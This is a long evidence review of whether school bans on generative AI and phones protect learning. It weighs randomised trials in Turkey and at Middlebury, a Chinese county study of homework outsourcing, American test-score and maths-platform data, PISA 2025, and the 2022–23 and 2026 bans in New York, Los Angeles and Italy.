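A phone ban is meant to protect lessons, so it can succeed even if students spend the whole evening on their phones. If all the banned use moved outside school (d = 1), a phone ban would still clear phones out of lessons, but an AI ban meant to stop students outsourcing their homework would achieve nothing.

A phone ban stops students from using their phones to get around an AI filter. A student whose phone is in a pouch can't photograph her worksheet for a chatbot in class, so a school that both filters AI and locks up phones should keep chatbots out of lessons better than a school that does only one.

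In the pouch schools, phone use fell sharply but average scores barely moved, which suggests that many students turned their attention to something other than schoolwork. Students whose school blocks chatbots could do the same. An AI ban might still bring a larger gain for each hour of use it prevents, since the loss on the unaided exam in the trial by Bastani and colleagues is much bigger than any effect in the phone studies. That gain depends on the ban preventing use at the times when students would have AI do their work for them.

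Enforcement would also be different. A teacher who sees a phone on a desk knows that the student has broken the rule, yet the Florida district still suspended Black students disproportionately. A teacher enforcing an AI ban on homework usually sees only the finished essay and has to judge whether a chatbot wrote it, so she will miss some cheating and may punish students who did the work themselves.

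## Experiments that gave AI to some students and withheld it from others

Experiments that give AI to some students and withhold it from others are the closest thing to a randomised trial of an AI ban. The students without AI are under a ban that works, because staff are in the room to enforce it. Two such experiments, one in a Turkish high school and one at an American college, reached opposite results.

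### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

The trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which a plain chatbot raised practice marks and lowered exam marks, took place at a large high school in autumn 2023. According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the 2024 version of the paper, about fifty classes in Grades 9 to 11 each spent four 90-minute sessions on the experiment. The sessions covered about 15% of the semester's maths.

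In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already covered and solved examples on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and finally took a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, so students who had solved the practice problems themselves were well prepared. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

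The classes differed only in the practice part. Some had their books and notes but no AI. Others also had laptops with a plain chatbot that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and was instructed to help with the problem at hand. The rest had an AI tutor with guardrails, which ran on the same model. Its hidden instructions included the correct solution and the mistakes teachers expected, and required it to give hints but never the whole answer. A teacher and a staff member made sure nobody opened other websites.

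The table shows the average marks. For each of the two AI groups, the figure is the no-AI average plus the researchers' estimate of the difference, adjusted for students' earlier grades.

| Group | Practice, out of 100 | Closed-book exam, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor with guardrails | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot lowered students' exam scores by 5.4 marks, or about 0.2 SD, which is close to the loss from laptops at West Point. The tutor more than doubled practice marks and its guardrails prevented the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had only books. The estimate is precise enough that a gain of more than about 2 marks is unlikely.

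AI also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam. A teacher who looked only at the practice marks would have thought the weaker students were catching up.

The chatbot may have done harm by teaching students wrong methods, or by letting them copy its answers and skip the practice. The first is plausible because GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. When the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it was right 51% of the time.

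To separate the explanations, the researchers compared problems the chatbot usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. If its faulty reasoning had taught students wrong methods, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems. Faulty reasoning lowered their practice marks but had no clear effect on their exam marks. Students were also as likely to lose practice marks to the chatbot's arithmetic slips as to its errors of reasoning, although a student reading the solution should have caught many of the slips. The researchers concluded that students were copying.

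The chat records support this. Students with the plain chatbot mostly asked for the answer. Students with the tutor sent more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly tried the problem themselves or asked for help with a step.

The researchers' own estimates, however, imply a loss of only 3.5 exam marks on problems where the chatbot never made a mistake, and that figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of the harm may therefore have come from the chatbot's wrong answers. Chatbots now rarely get school maths wrong, which largely removes this source of harm but also makes copying more rewarding. The trial can't show which effect matters more.

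Students did not notice the harm. Those who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those who had used the tutor overestimated how well they had done. So schools can't count on students to recognize when a chatbot is holding them back and stop using it.

The exam also came straight after the practice, so it measured what students could do an hour after the lesson. The gap between the groups may have grown or shrunk by the end of term.

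### An hour of study at Middlebury College

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment in spring 2025 at Middlebury, a small college in Vermont. They booked two computer rooms at a time for 211 undergraduates and randomly chose which room could use AI. Students put their phones away, and two proctors in each room watched for rule-breaking. In the room with AI, every computer had a ChatGPT account open in a browser tab.

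Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Everyone then took a short test without any help. About a week later, students came back and were given an unannounced second test and essay, both without AI.

About 70% of the students who were allowed AI used it. On the first test, students in the room without AI got 56.3% of the questions right, and students in the room with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later the gain was 3.9 points (0.21 SD). The later result is less certain, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. It has also changed as the researchers revised their analysis. In the March 2026 version, Contractor and Reyes put the immediate gain at 0.25 SD and the later one at 0.27 SD.

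These averages include students who were allowed to use AI but didn't. They are the right figures for a college choosing a rule, because it can allow AI but can't make anyone use it. For the students who did use AI, the estimated gains are 0.41 SD immediately and 0.30 SD a week later.

The result for essays was similar. Graders, who did not know which room an essay came from, rated the first essays from the AI room 0.34 SD higher, but AI had written part of them. The second essay is the better measure of learning because no one had AI while writing it. Students from the AI room still scored 0.24 SD higher on it, although this estimate is about as uncertain as the one for the later test.

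Students who had been allowed AI broke the rules of the first test more often than the others, by 5.6 percentage points according to the proctors' records and 9.6 points according to students' own admissions. Excluding the students who admitted it reduces the immediate gain on that test from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, while excluding those whom the proctors caught reduces it to 0.24 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later test does not have this problem.

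In the March version, the researchers suggested that using AI may weaken students' respect for rules against it. A simpler explanation is that these students already had ChatGPT open and logged in, while the others did not. Either way, a teacher who allows AI for practice and then gives a test on the same computers can expect some students to keep using it.

Students in the two rooms worked for about the same time. Those without AI spent 53% of it on writing and 44% on reading and searching. With AI, the share spent on writing was about 5 points lower and the share spent on reading and searching about 4 points higher. Among students allowed AI, 56% used the chatbot to explain concepts, the most common use, and 29% had it draft text.

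Middlebury students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain. Those who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3 points, which was close.

### Substituting for effort or complementing it

Students can use a chatbot as a substitute for their own effort or as a complement to it. Substitution means having the chatbot do the part of the assignment they were meant to learn from, and outsourcing homework is the extreme case. Students who use it as a complement still do that part themselves, but use the chatbot to do it better, for example by asking why a step in a proof works.

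Contractor and Reyes use a simple economic model to explain the difference. In it, a student divides her effort between reading and writing, and both add to her knowledge, which improves her essay. A chatbot that explains things makes each minute of reading more productive, so she learns more and has a reason to read more.

If a chatbot writes a student's essay, the quality of the essay no longer depends on what she knows or how well she writes, so she has less reason to improve either and learns less. In the model, students who care little about learning and mainly want the mark are more likely to have the chatbot write the essay, so the same chatbot can help some students and harm others.

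To test this, the researchers had an assistant read the chat records and sort the AI users by what they had asked for. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations (SDs), between each group and the students who had no AI.

| How students used AI | Share of AI users | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help them with the work | 61% | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
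| Both ways | 27% | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To do the work for them | 9% | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best first essays, but a week later they had no advantage. This fits the model, but the last row describes only six or seven students, and many of the later figures, including both for these students, are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The sorting also depends on how the researchers define the categories. Contractor and Reyes counted 32% of AI users as having AI do the work in their July 2026 version, compared with 9% in October.

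Students also chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who asked for explanations may have been students who would have learned more anyway.

Experiments that push students towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which researchers gave everyone the same AI tool and steered some students towards doing more of the work themselves. In four of the six, the steered students did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where students with the tutor outscored those with the plain chatbot by 0.18 SD.

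Written advice would be the cheapest intervention for a school to copy, but experiments that tested it had mixed results. Gallegos (2026) found a gain of 0.22 SD from written guidance on using AI. Franco and colleagues (2026) found that guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores. In secondary schools, Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) found that requiring students to take notes raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD.

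So a school rule about how students use AI could protect learning as well as a ban would, if students followed it. The guardrails on the tutor in Turkey enforced such a rule by preventing it from giving the answer. Written advice leaves the choice to the student, who may care mainly about the mark, like the student in the model.

### A semester in two Massachusetts classes

The experiments at the Turkish school and at Middlebury lasted a few hours per student. UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same* describes a comparison that lasted a semester. Christian Rojas, an economist, taught two back-to-back sections of an antitrust course with the same lectures, assignments and exams. He encouraged the 29 students in one section to use tools such as ChatGPT, gave them guidance, and required them to disclose their use. He barred the 28 students in the other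 section from using AI and gave them similar study support.

Both sections took their exams on paper, without notes or devices. Rojas and his colleagues found no measurable difference in exam scores or final grades. The students who could use AI said they spent less time on homework and exam preparation, took part more in class and were more satisfied with the course. Doing as well with less work would be a benefit, but the time figures are self-reported.

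The equal scores are weak evidence that AI made no difference. A simple comparison of two groups this small can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 SD or more. The loss in Turkey and the gain at Middlebury were both less than half that size, so the scores could easily have come out equal even if AI had an effect as large as either one.

Rojas also did not choose at random which students could use AI. They were already in one section or the other, and he gave AI to the afternoon section because afternoon sections usually do slightly worse. He did this to avoid exaggerating AI's benefits, but if that section was weaker, the comparison could have missed a small gain from AI.

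### Why the results differ

The task probably explains much of the difference between Turkey and Middlebury. In Turkey, students practised solving problems and then sat an exam on very similar ones. A chatbot that gave the answer took away the practice they needed for the exam. At Middlebury, the tests measured what students knew about a topic, which they could learn by reading or from the chatbot's explanations. A student who let ChatGPT draft two paragraphs had more time to read and lost some writing practice, which the multiple-choice tests did not measure. This matches the calculator studies, in which the loss came in Grade 4, when children are still learning arithmetic.

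Not all the evidence supports this explanation. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found slightly larger gains on problem-solving tasks than on tasks in which students acquire knowledge, the opposite of the pattern in the Turkey and Middlebury studies. That difference could easily be due to chance. The subject and the length of the study made no significant difference either. But these categories are broad, and "problem solving" can include both a student who copies answers and one who asks for hints.

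Copying was also easier in Turkey, because the chatbot already had the problem in its instructions and a student only had to ask for the answer and write it down. A 500-word essay takes more steps. The student has to explain what she wants, read the result and usually change it, and she may learn something from doing so. An ordinary worksheet is closer to the Turkish case, because a student can photograph it.

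The students also differed in motivation. Middlebury's students had volunteered for a study on learning, had an average grade of 3.68 out of 4 and earned tickets in a cash lottery for correct answers. The Turkish trial took in whole classes, including students who would not have volunteered for extra maths. In the economic model, the students who hand their work to AI are those who care less about learning, so a trial with volunteers will tend to make AI look better than it would in an ordinary school.

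Age may matter for the same reason. The Middlebury students were about 20, while the Turkish students were in Grades 9 to 11, and teenagers may find it harder to resist an instant answer. But adults can also do worse after using AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which software developers used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library and then did substantially worse on a test without it. Dumbalska, Bakker and Dubey (2026) ran randomised trials with 1,222 people and found that AI help made them less persistent and worse at working unaided. A policy that bans AI for children and assumes that older students can manage it would therefore be risky.

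These experiments provide less evidence about long-term effects. Students in the Turkish experiment were tested within the hour, those in the Middlebury experiment were tested after a week, and the Massachusetts experiment ran for a semester with too few students to show much. None of the experiments covers a school year, over which small losses could add up or students could learn to use AI better. Exam results from students who took up AI on their own, such as the Chinese students studied by Strömberg and colleagues, cover longer periods, but these students weren't randomly assigned to use it.

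Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised experiments and found that students who learned with AI scored 0.19 SD higher on tests taken without it, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29 SD. Many experiments in this field test tools that researchers designed to teach, which are more like the tutor in Turkey than the chatbot on a student's phone, so this result is not a good estimate of the average effect of leaving AI unrestricted. The same caveat applies to a study of AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found gains of 0.26 to 0.32 SD on exams without AI.

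### What a ban adds to the experiment

In Turkey the students without AI had no laptops, and at Middlebury proctors watched them. The restriction removed nearly all AI use (r close to 1 in the displacement formula), and students had no chance to make up for it elsewhere during the session (d close to 0). The results show what happens to learning when a restriction works for an hour or two, but not how much AI students still use when a district blocks ChatGPT on its network and they can use it at home.

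The Massachusetts course comes closer, since Rojas could not see the barred students do their homework. If some of them used AI anyway, the two sections would have become more alike, which would also help explain their equal scores. But the course compared a ban with guided use, while most schools considering a ban want to know how it compares with letting students use AI as they like.

To answer that question, researchers would have to assign some schools to ban AI and others not to restrict it, then follow both for a year, which none of these experiments did.

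Moving AI use from school to home could also change its effect. Contractor and Reyes warn that their students, working in a laboratory, had little else to do with the time AI saved them. At home, a student who finishes her essay in ten minutes can spend the rest of the evening on something else. Teachers can also see what students ask a chatbot in class, but nobody checks at home. If a classroom ban mostly stops students from asking for explanations and doesn't reduce copying at home, it could lower exam scores while reducing total AI use. How likely this is depends on how students use AI in class now, and none of these experiments measured that in an ordinary school.

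## Exam scores after students took up AI on their own

In the Turkish and Middlebury experiments, researchers chose the chatbot, the task and the time, whereas students who take up AI on their own pick a free app, use it at home and decide what to ask. Researchers have to follow these students' exam scores for months or years to find out how much harm a restriction could prevent. Two studies from 2026 tried to do this. One found very large losses in a Chinese county, and the other found almost no effect on test scores in American high schools.

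### Homework and exams in one Chinese county

Strömberg and colleagues studied a county in central China with more than a million people and an annual output per person of just under $6,000. In June 2025 the local education bureau asked 26,811 students in Grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the county's secondary students, when they had first used generative AI. Almost none had used it by autumn 2022, but about 80% had by the time of the survey. The most popular tools were Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

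The bureau also supplied up to 30 months of school records. Students took closed-book exams in every subject each month and did weekly homework on a digital platform, which logged when they opened and submitted each assignment. So the researchers could track each student's homework time, homework marks and exam scores before and after the student started using AI.

The researchers used staggered difference-in-differences, as the American study of phone pouches did, to compare the students who started using AI each month with students who never used it.

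Before students took up AI, their exam scores were within about 0.2% of the scores of students who never used it, and followed the same trend. After about six months of AI use, the AI users' homework marks were 18% higher, their time per assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, and their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. The results of students who never used AI barely changed.

The exam loss grew over those six months and then levelled off. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students needed time to learn how to get a chatbot to do their homework, and that gaps in their knowledge built up as they did so. In the Turkish trial, the loss appeared within a single session, but that chatbot's instructions already included the practice problems.

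Losses took longer to show in China's two entrance exams. Students take the Zhongkao at the end of Grade 9 for placement into high schools, and the Gaokao at the end of Grade 12. Gaokao scores alone determine college admission. Both exams cover several years of work, so a student who took up AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material without it. Students who had started at least two years before the exam scored 24% lower on the Zhongkao and 18% lower on the Gaokao. AI users as a whole, most of whom had started recently, scored 7% lower on average on each exam.

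Schools that shift marks to supervised exams hope students will then do their own homework. Students in this county already faced closed-book exams that would decide their education, but most of those who took up AI still seem to have had it do their homework.

### What a fall of 20% means

The researchers scaled the scores so that 100 is the average among students not yet using AI. A 20% fall is a drop from 100 to 80. Whether that is a large fall depends on how much scores usually vary between students. Students' averages across all seven to nine subjects vary much less than their scores in one subject, because a student who does badly in history may do well in physics.

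The table divides each fall by the matching spread. The last column for English and Chinese is calculated here from the other two.

| Monthly exam score | Fall after 6 to 10 months of AI use | Spread of scores (one SD) | Fall in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all subjects | 20 | 14.7 | 1.4 |
| Maths | 22 | 26.2 | 0.84 |
| English | 17 | 24.6 | 0.7 |
| Chinese | 9 | 20.6 | 0.4 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.4 SD moves a student from the middle of the county's ranking to about the bottom tenth, and the maths loss moves her to about the bottom fifth. Most education research reports effects for single subjects, so 0.7 or 0.8 SD is the fairer figure to compare with other studies.

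The Chinese loss is still very large. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* compares it with a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which found a gain of 0.31 SD. Strömberg and colleagues describe their loss as similar in size to the 17% loss in the Turkish trial, but comparing percentages is misleading because the Turkish students' exam marks were low even without AI. Their 17% loss was only about 0.2 SD, and the Chinese maths loss was about four times as big.

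The loss was greater for students who used AI more. Those who reported up to an hour a week lost 5%, and those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. Boys lost 21.6% and girls 18.4%, mostly because boys used AI for more hours.

Social science subjects such as politics and geography had the largest losses, averaging 27%. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that chatbots mainly harm subjects in which students learn by solving problems. A student can also fail to learn geography if a chatbot answers questions she would otherwise have had to read the chapter to answer.

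Students in Grades 7 to 9 lost 24%, compared with 17% in Grades 10 to 12. Teachers told the researchers that the older students had more supervised work and used AI more sparingly. But on the American maths platform that Rismanchian and colleagues studied, practice time fell far more in high school than in middle school. A district therefore can't assume that younger teenagers are safer. The risk seems to depend on how much unsupervised work students have and how easily they can get a chatbot.

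The strongest third of students, judged by their scores before AI, lost 24%, and the weakest third lost 16%. AI use therefore narrowed the gap between them, but only because the strong students' scores fell more.

### Students who kept their homework time

Students who did not use AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, while more than half of AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. These faster students got very high homework marks, about what chatbots score on similar questions, but very low exam scores.

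Strömberg and colleagues count AI users as outsourcing if they finish the work in under 50 minutes. By that definition, 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months were outsourcing. Half of these students took less than 45 minutes, which the researchers treat as having the chatbot do all the work.

The other 19% took about as long as students without AI and did about as well in exams. Their homework marks were higher, which suggests they did use AI on their homework. Their exam scores were close to average before they took up AI, so they do not seem to have been unusually strong students.

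Among these teenagers, who chose their own tools, the harm therefore came with using AI to avoid the work. Those who used AI but kept working scored no better in exams than non-users who spent the same time.

The researchers could not see what students typed into the chatbots, so they split students by homework time alone. They warn against concluding that longer homework would fix the problem. The students who took longer may have had stricter parents, or may have known better how to learn with a chatbot. Making the others spend an hour on homework would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

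The size of the loss is also hard to explain by the time saved. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, only 5 to 6% of the 42 to 44 hours they spent studying, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues argue that working through problems teaches more per hour than most other study, and that students who skip it get less out of the next lesson. They also think that students who outsourced their weekend homework outsourced smaller weekday tasks too. All of this is plausible, but they did not measure it.

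The loss seems to have shrunk as AI spread. Among students who had used AI for exactly five months, the loss was about 25% in early 2023 and about 16% in June 2025. The researchers also followed one group of early users and found that their loss shrank similarly, so the change does not come only from different students taking up AI. They suggest that students or teachers adapted.

### Doubts about the Chinese estimate

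Every estimate depends on when students said they first used AI, and some had to recall a date more than two years in the past. Teachers told them to check the registration date in their apps, but nobody verified that they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started falling before the reported date, but scores did not fall early. They add that dates that were too early would make the loss seem to build up more slowly without changing its final size.

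The earliest reported start dates are still a problem. The estimates for early 2023 rely on students who said they had started using AI by autumn 2022, and the group that the researchers followed over time reported starting in October 2022. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Doubao in August 2023. These students may have counted an older homework app as generative AI, or got the date wrong. It is hard to see how the tools available that autumn could have cut exam scores by a quarter within five months.

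This weakens the finding that the loss shrank, because that change is measured from those first estimates. It also weakens the two-year figures for the entrance exams, which depend on students who said they had started by June 2023, when few in the county used AI. The 20% fall in monthly exam scores is more reliable because it is based on more students and later dates.

The comparison group is another concern, because by June 2025 only about a fifth of students had never used AI. These students resembled the others in gender, family income and earlier scores, and using later adopters as an extra comparison group gave the same result. But an event in a student's life could have both lowered her scores and led her to use AI. The World Bank's article gives the example of parents who leave to find work elsewhere, as many in China do. Their children's scores tend to drop, and a child left with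 a grandparent may also start asking a chatbot for homework help.

Strömberg and colleagues checked how often students who did not use AI had falls of this size, and found only five with a drop of 20% over six months. Few students used AI in 2022 and 2023, so most of those whose parents left would not have used it. Such events therefore cannot explain most of the loss, though they may explain a little of it.

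Teachers might also have changed their exams as more students used AI, so the researchers looked at county-wide exams, in which students at different schools answer the same questions. The loss on those exams was about 23%. Students who never used AI also did no worse in classes with many AI users.

All of this evidence comes from one county, where classes have 50 to 60 students and the education bureau both ran the survey and supplied the records. The researchers consider the county typical of Chinese counties away from the rich coast, but that doesn't make it typical of places like Norway or New York.

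### Homework from Friday to Sunday

For some students, the records include the time of day they opened and submitted each assignment. They did this homework mainly between Friday and Sunday, when the school's web filter and phone rules do not apply.

Suppose a tenth of this county's AI use happens at school (s = 0.1 in the displacement formula), and a ban removes 80% of that use, none of which moves elsewhere. Total use then falls by 8%. If the harm is proportional to use, the ban would recover about 0.07 SD of the 0.84 SD that the average user lost in maths. A school ban could therefore recover very little of even a very large loss if the loss comes from weekend homework.

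Schools could easily have missed the problem. Among students who did not use AI, a fall this large in a single subject happened in about 4% of monthly records, so it would not have alarmed a teacher who saw only her own subject. Parents saw the whole report card, but exam scores fell gradually while homework marks rose.

Strömberg and colleagues suggest telling students what they lose by outsourcing work to AI, giving closed-book exams more weight, and having parents and teachers monitor time spent on homework instead of marks. The county's platform already records the time, so a teacher could ask about an assignment that took 25 minutes. But a student who knew this could leave the page open for an hour while doing something else.

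### Test scores in American high schools

*Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026) compares areas instead of students because its data do not show which students used AI. It estimates how much people in each area used ChatGPT for schoolwork from how far ChatGPT use there dropped in the summer holidays.

The study used Google's index of searches for "chatgpt" and, for 15 states, a count of visits to OpenAI's websites. In 2023 and 2024, school-year activity was more than 50% above summer activity. Areas where activity dropped more in summer probably had more people using ChatGPT for schoolwork, so the author checked whether test scores were lower than usual in the places and years with bigger drops.

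Areas where students use more AI may also have been recovering from the pandemic faster or slower than others, which would distort the comparison. To check for this, the author ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis on children in Grades 3 to 8. Most of them were too young to use ChatGPT much for schoolwork, so any apparent effect would suggest that something else was driving the results. The estimates were close to zero, especially in the elementary grades. The check is less convincing for Grades 7 and 8, since children of that age had large losses in China.

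For high schools, the study covers about 20,000 school-level results in each of maths, English and science in 2023 and 2024. Where the summer drop was 10 percentage points larger, the share of students who passed was 0.05 points higher in maths, 0.03 points higher in English and 0.13 points higher in science, but none of these differences is distinguishable from zero. Results for individual grades were positive in some cases and negative in others, and the shares of students in the lowest and highest score bands hardly changed. Estimates for the SAT and ACT were slightly negative but very imprecise, because they compare only 51 state averages over two years.

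The author expected AI to harm learning but found no effect, and suggests three possible reasons. Students may outsource less work to AI than people think, they may catch up when an important test approaches, or the work they avoid may not have taught them much.

### How both results could be true

Small losses among American students would not be surprising, but losses as large as the Chinese ones should have shown up. On average, 39% of American students in these data pass their maths test. If scores are normally distributed and a student who outsources her work to AI loses 0.84 SD in maths, her chance of passing would drop from 39% to about 13%.

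An area whose summer drop is one standard deviation larger than average would have a pass rate about 2.6 points lower than the average area's if ten more students in every hundred outsourced there. The estimates rule out a difference of more than about 0.7 points. Either American students lost much less than Chinese ones, or the size of the summer drop is a poor indicator of how many students outsource.

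The second is quite possible. If an area's ChatGPT activity is 150 in a school month and 100 in a summer month, school-year use is 50% higher. An area with 300 and 200 gets the same figure, although its students may be using ChatGPT twice as much. The measure also includes college students and leaves out other chatbots. With a measure this rough, the estimated effect tends to be closer to zero than the true effect.

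The measure also stopped working in 2025, when the summer drop in ChatGPT use disappeared. The author attributes this to people using ChatGPT so much for personal purposes that schoolwork no longer stood out. The main results therefore end in 2024 and leave out much of the growth in student use.

In China too, the measured effect on average scores depends on when a study ends. Strömberg and colleagues calculate from the loss per user and the share of students using AI that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4% by June 2024 and by 9.9% by June 2025. The loss grew mainly because many more students had started using AI. Losses take up to two years to show in exams that cover several years' work, so the American tests in 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, came too early to show them.

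The exams also differ. The county's monthly exams often resemble the homework, so a student who skips the homework misses the practice that would help on them. American state tests are less closely tied to particular assignments. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese students also did worse on the entrance exams, which outside experts write.

The Chinese estimate may also be too high. Its direction fits with the Turkish trial, but no other study in this field has found a loss that large, and the problem with the earliest dates is serious. The American estimate shows that average scores did not collapse in 2023 and 2024. It can't show what happened to the students who outsourced their work to AI, because its data don't separate them from their classmates.

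### Practice time on an American maths platform

Rismanchian and colleagues' study of ALEKS, McGraw Hill's maths platform, runs to the end of 2025. It can detect students outsourcing their work to AI more directly, because it compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't.

Time spent practising word problems fell by 27% in college and 31% in high school. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that the average time on a word problem went from about four minutes to less than three, while time on graph problems stayed about the same. If students had become faster at maths, they should have sped up on both. The earlier trend can't explain the drop either, because before ChatGPT, students at both levels had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems.

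The researchers ran a second check using the company's college placement test. Eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, students who took it unsupervised spent 12% less time on word problems, relative to graph problems. Supervised students showed no change. Faster reading or better teaching would have affected both groups, whereas a chatbot would help only the unsupervised students.

The test results show a similar pattern, as the odds of a correct answer on supervised word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. The software normally picks questions to suit each student, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers used only questions it assigned at random. Students took the test after having the chance to practise on the platform, so the fall suggests that they learned less from practising.

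FutureEd reports a larger drop, from about 80% of supervised word problems correct to about 60%. This doesn't match the estimate by Rismanchian and colleagues, a 25% cut in the odds of a correct answer, which would lower 80% correct (odds of 4 to 1) to 75% (3 to 1). The 60% probably comes from raw yearly averages, which also change when the mix of questions changes. Rismanchian and colleagues compared the same questions over time, so a drop of about five points is the better estimate, though their plausible range includes a drop of about eleven.

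The researchers did not observe students using AI, and the students whose practice they timed were not the ones who took the placement test, so they can't show that any particular student used AI to do her practice and then failed. But the pattern is hard to explain without AI, and it is evidence of a real loss in the United States, though a much smaller one than in China.

Rismanchian told FutureEd that he doesn't think simply banning AI is the answer. He wants students to value learning enough to resist handing their work over to AI. Most of the practice he studied happens where teachers can't see it, so a ban would also depend on students' self-restraint.

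### AI use and science scores in PISA 2025

PISA 2025 asked 15-year-olds in dozens of countries how often they used chatbots for schoolwork. It covers many more countries than the other studies here, but because it measured AI use and science scores at the same time, it can show that the two are correlated but not that one causes the other.

On average across OECD countries, 86% of students had used AI for at least one of four purposes, and about one in five used it almost every day. The table compares the science scores of AI users and non-users, after the OECD adjusted for family background.

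| Purpose | Use almost every day | Use about once or twice a week | Use twice a month or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To help me learn" | Lower | About the same | Lower |
| Summarising, research or drafting | Lower | Lower | Lower |

Moderate users still did better than both rare and daily users when the task was to summarise a text or look into a new topic. The difference was smaller for drafting written work, the use closest to having AI do the student's work.

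Non-users scored higher even though they tended to come from poorer families, so family income does not explain their lead. Other differences between the groups might explain it. For example, students who struggle in science have more reason to ask a chatbot for help, which would produce low scores among heavy users even if the chatbot did no harm. Daily users also reported more curiosity than other students, so they are not just the students who have lost interest.

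Comparing countries does not settle whether AI affects scores either, because AI use varies widely among the education systems with the best science results. *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports that the OECD found AI had led to a decline in skills and scores. The OECD itself is more cautious, saying the pattern may reflect who uses AI and how. Hong also notes that scores in reading, maths and science have been dropping since 2003, long before chatbots.

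Students in 2025 reported about 1.4 hours of homework a day, 11% less than in 2022. That would fit with the shorter homework times in China and on ALEKS, but students may also have had less homework to do.

PISA also asked students whether they had been set tasks in lessons that involved judging the quality of information produced by AI. About six in ten said yes, with national figures from 31% to more than 80%. Students who had done such tasks and used AI at least weekly to help them learn scored slightly higher in science than non-users and occasional users. This is the most encouraging result for integrated use in PISA, but it is weak. The tasks alone had no clear link with scores once the OECD adjusted for students' and schools' social background, and better schools may be more likely to set them.

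Students from poorer families were less likely to have had these tasks. A school that bans AI from lessons can still hand out a printed chatbot answer with mistakes in it and ask the class to find them. If it doesn't teach students to check a chatbot's answers, they will have to learn at home, where only some have a parent who can show them.

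## The bans in New York, Los Angeles and Norway

In 2026 New York City, Los Angeles and Norway restricted generative AI at school, where a rule is easiest to enforce. However, the largest learning losses measured so far came from homework, which students do out of their teachers' sight. The two American districts had already blocked ChatGPT in the winter after its release, but both changed course within a year.

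### The first blocks, 2022–23

Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Mills Rodrigo reports that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. New York officials said they feared the chatbot would harm learning and doubted its accuracy, while Los Angeles officials wanted to protect academic honesty until they had assessed the risks.

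The blocks were easy to set up because ChatGPT was a single website, but students with phones could still open it. The blocks also did not cover older homework apps such as Photomath, which turns a photo of a maths problem into a worked solution. At a city press conference in 2026, state senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, said that students had Photomath when he was teaching and that the education department gave teachers no guidance on it (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2026).

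In May 2023 David Banks, then New York's schools chancellor, said the city would embrace ChatGPT's potential. He wrote that knee-jerk fear had obscured what the technology could do for students and teachers, and that students would need to understand it in their working lives. In August Alberto Carvalho, the Los Angeles superintendent, said his district was considering a more permissive policy. Los Angeles later let students aged 13 or over use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons on responsible behaviour online.

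Neither district published figures on how its block affected students' AI use, cheating or exam results. Banks therefore had no evidence that the block had failed, only a judgement about what students would need. Three years later, New York City officials admitted they still had little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

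### Italy's block in spring 2023

Researchers did study one block from the same period, but it covered all of Italy, and they looked at programmers, not students. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and adding an age check.

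*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses difference-in-differences to compare the hourly output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. The sample is more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made much more use of tools for getting round internet blocks.

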